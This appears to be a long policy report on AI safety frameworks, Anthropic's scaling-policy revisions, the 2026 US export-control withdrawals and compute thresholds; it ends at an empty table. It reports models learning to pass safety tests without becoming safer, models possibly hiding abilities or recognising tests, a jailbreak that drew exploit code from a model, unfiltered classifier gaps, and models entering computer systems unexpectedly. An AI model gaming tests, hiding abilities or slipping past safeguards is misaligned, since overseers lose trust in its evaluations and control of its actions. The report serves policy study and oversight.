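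The Oxford researchers imagine a programming assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Some of these users are security professionals who object when it refuses a request, often with good reason. If the assistant learns that complying usually satisfies people, it may gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. Learning new skills could also overwrite some of its safety training, because the same weights hold both. After six months, the original test results would no longer describe the assistant.

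Repeating the tests continuously may not solve this, because the model could also learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer. Oxford AIGI suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model learns, separating the parts that learn from those that support safe behaviour, and giving regulators continuous access. In January 2026 it judged that frontier models were still some way from learning like this at scale, and that none of these measures was fully developed.

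It also proposes limiting how far a model may drift from the version that passed the tests, and requiring a new evaluation if it exceeds that limit. Drift has to be measured from that original version. If a model's refusal rate fell by a tenth of a percentage point each day, a check against the previous day's version would show almost no change, but after six months the rate would be 18 points lower.

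## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a safety plan revised as models changed

A written safety plan can also go out of date, because its authors have to guess what future models will be able to do. Anthropic published the first plan of the modern type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, when language models were "essentially chat interfaces" (Anthropic, 2026). By July 2026, Anthropic had issued nine versions, five of them that year. The most important revision, in February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause if it could not keep the risk acceptably low.

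### If-then commitments

Under the first version, if a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic would have to put a stricter set of safeguards in place. Each set was called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 was for more dangerous ones, such as a model that could help people make biological weapons. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model without adequate protection.

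Anthropic hoped that the rule would make its staff finish safeguards on time, since launches would depend on them, and that other companies would make similar promises. Both happened, at least partly. Anthropic says the rule led it to build better filters for weapons-related content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar plans within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic.

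The policy's later levels were a weakness from the start. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not know what protection would suit models several generations away. It promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below, but dropped that promise in March 2025.

Even the detailed parts soon became outdated. After the first year, Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its own rules. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting or taking the best of several attempts, so they may have underestimated the models' abilities. The policy also called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a model with six times the effective compute (a measure that combines computation with better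 algorithms) reached a threshold. Anthropic could not estimate this margin with confidence. It judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

In version 2.0 Anthropic therefore stopped specifying the tests in advance and required an argument that each model was far enough below the thresholds. If the company could not show this, it had to act as though the model might have reached them.

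| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Arguments replace fixed tests; longest interval between full assessments rises from three months to six |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds for state weapons programmes and AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
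| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; confirms that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, can request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a risk report |

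Anthropic published the first four versions of the policy over 20 months and the last five within 134 days. On 2 December 2026, it still listed version 3.4 as current.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was a model's ability to give people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model's system card describes a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%.

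Improving the policy did not prove that Anthropic could carry it out. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold that requires Level 3 safeguards. It had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, stayed at Level 2.

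The safeguards have several parts, which Anthropic outlined in 2024 and has since developed:

- Classifiers, which are separate AI models, check requests and answers in real time and block content that could help with these weapons.
- Slower monitoring examines suspicious exchanges again, with a stronger model if necessary.
- Staff and paid outsiders search for jailbreaks, meaning prompts that defeat the safeguards, and Anthropic updates the classifiers to resist them.
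- Trusted users with a legitimate need can get exemptions from the classifiers.
- Security controls protect the model's weights, for instance by requiring more than one person to approve access.

Several imperfect layers of protection can be much stronger than one. If three filters each miss a fifth of dangerous requests, and their misses are independent, only one dangerous request in 125 gets past all three. But wording that gets past one filter may well get past another, so the real protection is probably weaker.

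Anthropic designed the filters mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise, and the security controls have limits too. Version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the release of Opus 4, exempted ASL-3 security from having to stop sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft. That is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights private, but publishing them would also give large numbers of people an unprotected model.

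The safeguards also had a gap for most of their first year. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that the biology classifiers were off for its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, which left 133 million exchanges unfiltered. The if-then rule had led Anthropic to build the classifiers, but the company also needed a way to check that they were running everywhere they should.

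### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had expected thresholds to produce clear answers, and hoped that evidence of a model crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act as well. Instead it ended up in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high, because answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon.

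Part of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn through laboratory work and find hard to write down. If novices can't get far without it, a model that gives perfect written instructions may still add little danger. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

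The most direct way to find out whether AI models help novices with laboratory work is to test people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted procedures that model part of the work of making a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference of one person.

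The trial found no significant benefit from AI, but with so few successes it could have missed a large one. A standard 95% interval around the ratio of those two rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by nearly four-fifths or almost tripled it. Researchers would need around 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%.

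Hong and colleagues combined the individual tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit but doesn't establish one. The result is also hard to apply to the people of most concern, because paid volunteers who give up after a few weeks are a poor guide to someone prepared to spend years on a weapon, like the man in Brent and McKelvey's example.

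The models tested were old by the time the results came out. The novices did their laboratory work between June and August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. In between, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which helped non-experts much more than Claude Sonnet 3.5 had. Anthropic complains that laboratory studies in general take so long that stronger models are available when they finish. A larger trial would give a more precise answer, but recruiting 860 people would probably delay the results further.

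The lower threshold is easier to apply in practice, because Anthropic assumes that its strongest models may have passed it. In its September 2026 system card, the company treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for non-novel weapons. The current version of the policy also has a higher threshold, for weapons that nobody has made before. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could rely on the model instead of a world-leading specialist to design and use a weapon with effects comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

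In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would catch a sudden jump in advance. The higher threshold is even harder to test directly. Researchers can give a novice a known and harmless laboratory procedure, but a realistic test of designing a new weapon would involve the work they want to prevent.

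### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic solved the problem internally by taking precautions, since it could install the safeguards at a reasonable cost without being certain that it needed them. Other companies and governments had no rule requiring such precautions, and "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for asking them to act. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the stricter levels by itself. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

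Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two are close on biological weapons, where Anthropic will at least maintain its ASL-3 protections. They differ more at the threshold for automated AI research, where Anthropic thinks every leading developer should have security that could probably withstand theft attempts by most states, which RAND calls Security Level 4. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep central logs of all important AI development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble. The research might lead to that level of security, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it will.

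Anthropic added commitments to publish two kinds of document. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, where it sets public goals with target dates and grades its own progress, though it does not treat the goals as binding. The second is a Risk Report, published every three to six months. Unlike system cards, which focus on individual models, a Risk Report gives an overall judgement of the danger and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. The reports cover models in internal use if they pose significantly greater risks than those Anthropic has already analysed.

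The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold, and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers then see a nearly complete version and have 30 days to comment publicly.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also contains promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay its work until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their protection. Neither promise applies when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

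### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses to build safeguards and the rest carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic wrote in the policy that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

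Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, gave further reasons in a long post, which Williams and Freund summarise. He describes how much effort the ASL-3 protections took and doubts that sufficient regulation is coming. The old policy also created a bad incentive. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would force a company to pause, the people who interpret the tests have a strong reason to decide that it hasn't. When the results are ambiguous, they can nearly always find a respectable argument for that conclusion. Without the forced pause, Anthropic can admit more freely that a model is dangerous.

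The case depends partly on what a pause would achieve. Anthropic assumes that rivals would continue much as before. Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, think a pause could have credibly signalled that the company took the risks seriously, and might have led others to act. A report in which the company called the risk unacceptable and then defended going ahead would get less attention than a pause. No leading developer had stopped for this reason before February 2026, so neither side had a real example to cite.

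### The objection that the promises had begun to bind

Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic dropped its commitments when they began to bind. A promise to stop requires little of a company while its models are far below the threshold. If the company withdraws the promise as its models get close, the promise may never have constrained the company.

The old threshold for AI research supports his objection. Under version 2.2, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the resulting risks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule this out confidently. Version 3.0, which took effect 14 days later, removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.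 On the day it took effect, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company would soon keep off general sale because of its hacking ability.

Anthropic withdrew a requirement just as its staff were finding it hard to argue that the requirement did not apply. The timing doesn't prove a motive, and a policy rewrite of this size must have been under way for some time. Anthropic had also promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by models clearly beyond Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 without having decided that the threshold was met.

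The objection is weaker for biological weapons, because Anthropic kept ASL-3, the only stricter level it had reached. The old pause commitment was also less firm than many people believed. From the beginning, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. Version 2.0 widened the exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for failing to correct the impression that the promise was binding.

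Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, mainly because losing the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. They still wanted more unconditional commitments, such as minimum spending on safety goals or board approval before Anthropic releases very capable models. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

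Version 3.0 also dropped all mention of hacking, which the old policy had listed as an ability under active assessment, without a formal threshold. As a result, the decision six weeks later to withhold Mythos Preview fell outside the safety plan. The current version still has no threshold for hacking.

### Two Risk Reports and their reviewers

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the new system. METR agreed with the report's claim about automated research but concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support it. The review process was useful here because an outsider identified poor reasoning behind a plausible conclusion.

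The second report, in August, makes a more elaborate argument about whether Anthropic's models might work against the company. Anthropic breaks the argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide and that existing safeguards would probably limit the harm from known faults. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. A single test result can undermine an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability, whereas this argument requires Anthropic to defend many uncertain judgements.

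METR staff reviewed this part too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight because they relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing. The review came out on 20 October, about two months after the report.

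Mowshowitz had expected little from the reports and now says he was wrong. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *Anthropic Risk Report*, he welcomes how much new and sometimes alarming information Anthropic disclosed without having to, provided that it is not silently leaving out the worst. The failure to filter contractors' traffic is a good example of such a disclosure. Disclosing mistakes gives outsiders something to check, but they still depend on the company to find and report them.

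Reports published up to six months apart can fall behind the models, as quarterly ones can. Anthropic has partly allowed for this by requiring itself to publish a new analysis within 30 days if it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly.

Anthropic has also met at least one Roadmap goal early. In February it set a goal of having, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal on 6 October with an automated system, in a comparison covering bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, so this is better evidence that the work was useful than that the standard was high.

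### How OpenAI and Google handle the same problems

OpenAI introduced its plan, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. In the rewrite, OpenAI added a review at least once a year and stopped tracking persuasion, one of the risks for which it had rated o1 medium. The company kept an exception much like Anthropic's old one. If a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

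OpenAI also chose precaution when its biology results became ambiguous. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached its "High" threshold, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews such evidence and advises the company's leaders.

Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. To allow for uncertainty, the framework sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of ability, or "critical capability level". In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google released the model with extra safeguards and continued to investigate whether it had reached the critical level.

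An alert threshold gives staff time to prepare, unless the next model passes both thresholds at once. Anthropic had this difficulty with its sixfold margin, which it gave up because it could not say how much warning the margin would provide. Like Anthropic, Google recommends security levels for the whole field, and it argues that one company's protection is worth much less if others don't adopt it.

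### A threshold met and a voluntary pause

Anthropic's new policy had its first serious test in November 2026. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors on the 10th that it had met the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

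This supports Karnofsky's point about incentives, because Anthropic used a forecast to declare that a threshold had been met, well before the evidence required it to. Under the old policy, the same announcement could have obliged it to stop. But the immediate consequences are unclear. Outside review is compulsory when a report covers a *model* that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has named no such model. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

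Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead may also rarely apply. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Anthropic nevertheless slowed down. In October, it had warned investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). It had also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly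 to secure the weights and improve its alignment work, though no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later models.

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the leading time horizon grows by about 30% in six weeks and 9% in 14 days. Both delays are modest by that measure, but six weeks is long enough to complete some of the safety work Anthropic had planned. The delays will also show whether rivals overtake Anthropic in the meantime, which is some of the evidence missing from the argument in February.

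In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with access to a company's work. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Without such a law, Anthropic can end its pause whenever it chooses.

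## The US model withdrawals of June 2026: governments respond to new capabilities

Anthropic paused voluntarily in November, but in June 2026 the US government had taken the company's best models off the market against its wishes. The Commerce Department did this without a new law by applying export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

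| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary government access to new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts both models, and Anthropic withdraws them worldwide |
| 26 June | Commerce lets some American organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group |
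| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### Early access for the government

The order of 2 June responded to the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. The order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Developers could also work with officials to choose those partners.

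Under the order, this access comes before a model's release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) instead places it before the model's public release.

When capabilities change fast, a threshold based on what a model can do works better than one based on a fixed amount of computation. But this threshold covers only hacking, so it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking and dangerously good at biology. It is also classified, so outsiders can't check it.

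Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that a mandatory scheme would need an existing statute or a new one from Congress, so he could not easily have created one through the order alone. Ten days later, the Commerce Department acted under an existing statute. The Brennan Center (2026) observes that the new testing process could not have been ready by then.

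### The bypass and the fix

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the filters that stop users from accessing the hacking abilities Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from accessing either model, whether in the United States or abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

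Fuller accounts of the government's reasons came from individuals. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An unnamed official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Neither of Anthropic's two public accounts mentions such a refusal.

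Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and argued that the bypass was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, an attacker would have gained nothing by using Fable 5 to produce it.

But testing a bypass on easy flaws shows only the minimum it can unlock. To find its full effect, testers would have to try it on flaws that only a model as strong as Mythos 5 can exploit. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it describes covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

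Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could produce the same exploit in Anthropic's tests. The new classifier therefore probably did little to prevent that exploit, and it matters mainly if the technique would also have worked on harder targets. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

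Anthropic also committed to giving the government expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to dedicate staff and compute to joint research.

The public record does not show which of these changes persuaded the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote only that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" and to ensure agreement across the government, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

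Part of the difficulty was that developers and officials had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft considers how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. A shared scale could make decisions more consistent, but the companies writing it have an interest in lenient scores.

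### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first gave access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, a source told Axios. The public launch came 13 days after the limited launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) does not report any particular fault in GPT-5.6 that prompted the request, or any change to the model before its wider release.

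### A fast order and a slow statute

Agencies usually make rules by publishing a draft and inviting comments, which can take months. Commerce avoided this by sending Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a company to get a licence for particular exports. Rozenshtein notes that the government had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The law firm Mayer Brown later described the letter's two legal grounds. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

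Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that much of this was new. Commerce had apparently never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreign person. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, which left a court little time to decide.

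Speed also led to a practical mistake. Rozenshtein warned that a ban on foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restrictions.

A statute is much slower. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect in January 2027, about 18 months later. If the leading time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold over that period. At the federal level, *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was still a discussion draft on the day Trump signed his order. But a statute lets companies read their duties in advance and lets courts compare an official's decision with a published standard.

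Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to stop a release, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic did not object to that power, but complained that the government had not used a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A statute could require such a process and still let officials act quickly, for example by letting them stop a release for a few weeks while they publish their evidence and a court reviews it.

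### Whether this amounts to licensing

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that no single step creates a licensing system, but that together the steps let the administration set standards, decide who gets early access and control when models reach the public. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, so it had good reason to doubt that a government request was voluntary. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because the government acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

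After reports that the White House had given GPT-5.6 a green light, an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belong to the companies. The America First Policy Institute supports the order and argues that it formalises what developers were already doing. OpenAI, for instance, already had a programme that gave trusted defenders early access to its models.

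Lutnick's use of "approve" is consistent with what the official said, because Fable 5 was under export controls at the time and Anthropic did need permission. OpenAI seems to have been legally free to refuse the government's request, but a request from a government that can remove a product within hours carries a threat, even if no one states it. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what the leading developers faced in the summer of 2026.

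The denial is harder to assess because the framework is secret. The administration completed it by early August but planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Advocacy groups asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), but it was still secret in October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, a follow-up for Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who can see it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos Preview.

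### What the public rules require

Europe and three American states have published their rules. The EU's AI Act and the state laws are binding. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York law's revenue threshold, reporting deadline and start date.

| Rules | Trigger | Updating the safety framework | Reporting serious incidents | Start |
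|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the European Commission | Assessment at least every 12 months | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025, with enforcement of the Act's duties from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Review at least once a year; material changes published within 30 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
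| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Review at least once a year | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

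A yearly review is slow when the leading time horizon grows tenfold in a year. That may matter little for Anthropic, which revises its policy more often, but it matters for a company that would do only what the law requires. Under the EU code, developers must generally send regulators a new risk report on their most capable models at least every six months.

The incident deadlines do not solve this problem, because they start only when something goes wrong. A company that discovers in testing that its new model can write exploits usually has no incident to report. Under the EU code and California's law, it must instead describe the risks when it releases the model. The release may come months after staff began using the model, though California also requires periodic summaries of the risks from internal use.

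The EU's AI Act also sets out in law the power that the US government improvised in June. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. California's law relies on disclosure and fines.

### Why training compute is a poor guide to reasoning models

Training compute was a reasonable proxy for capability when most improvement came from larger pretraining runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it, and so did his administration's rule on exporting model weights, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. Compute is a less reliable proxy for the capability of reasoning models, as DeepSeek-R1 shows.

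A common estimate of training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters a model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. V3-Base, the model under R1, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

If R1's additional training used a twentieth as much compute as its base model, in line with its chip hours, the total was about 3.5 × 10^24 floating-point operations, roughly a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. On that estimate, a regulator who looked only at training compute would have seen a 5% increase, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 79.8%.

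California's law counts RL compute towards the total, and that amount may grow as developers use a larger share of their compute for RL.

Other ways of improving a model add little or nothing to the total. The thresholds exclude inference compute, and distillation gives a model some of its teacher's ability without the compute that trained the teacher.

A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after three years a developer needs a twenty-seventh as much compute for the same result. A model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold.

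Despite this, training compute has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, and their results can mislead. A legal duty that depended on whether a model gave "meaningful" help to a novice would also be much easier for companies to dispute than one based on compute.

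A compute threshold also doesn't have to measure danger precisely if it only decides whom regulators examine. If a harmless model is above the line, its developer has to run some tests and file some paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the line is a more serious error. It is more likely to happen with smaller companies and developers of open models than with the largest developers, whose biggest training runs should easily exceed the thresholds. The revenue thresholds add to the problem, since a young company with an excellent model and $400 million in annual revenue would avoid California's most extensive duties.

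Compute therefore makes a good first filter if regulators can also add models on other grounds. The European Commission can designate models that fall below its compute threshold. From 2027, California officials must consider each year whether the law's definitions need updating, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

### Deadlines under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some.

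By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The controls should, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's models had got into Hugging Face's systems this way in July.

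The minimum standards are due about four months after the signing, slightly longer than the leading time horizon takes to double. That is quick compared with a statute, and the auditors should start at least a year before Illinois requires annual audits. But for up to a month they may have no minimum standards to check the companies against. They also have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses a deadline breaks a public promise without breaking the law.

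## Comparing the cases: response times and ways to plan

Companies and officials sometimes responded to new AI capabilities within days, but they took months or years when they needed a new test, policy or law.

| Case | What changed | Who noticed, and how | Forecast? | Safeguard or rule affected | Response time | Before or after wider access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
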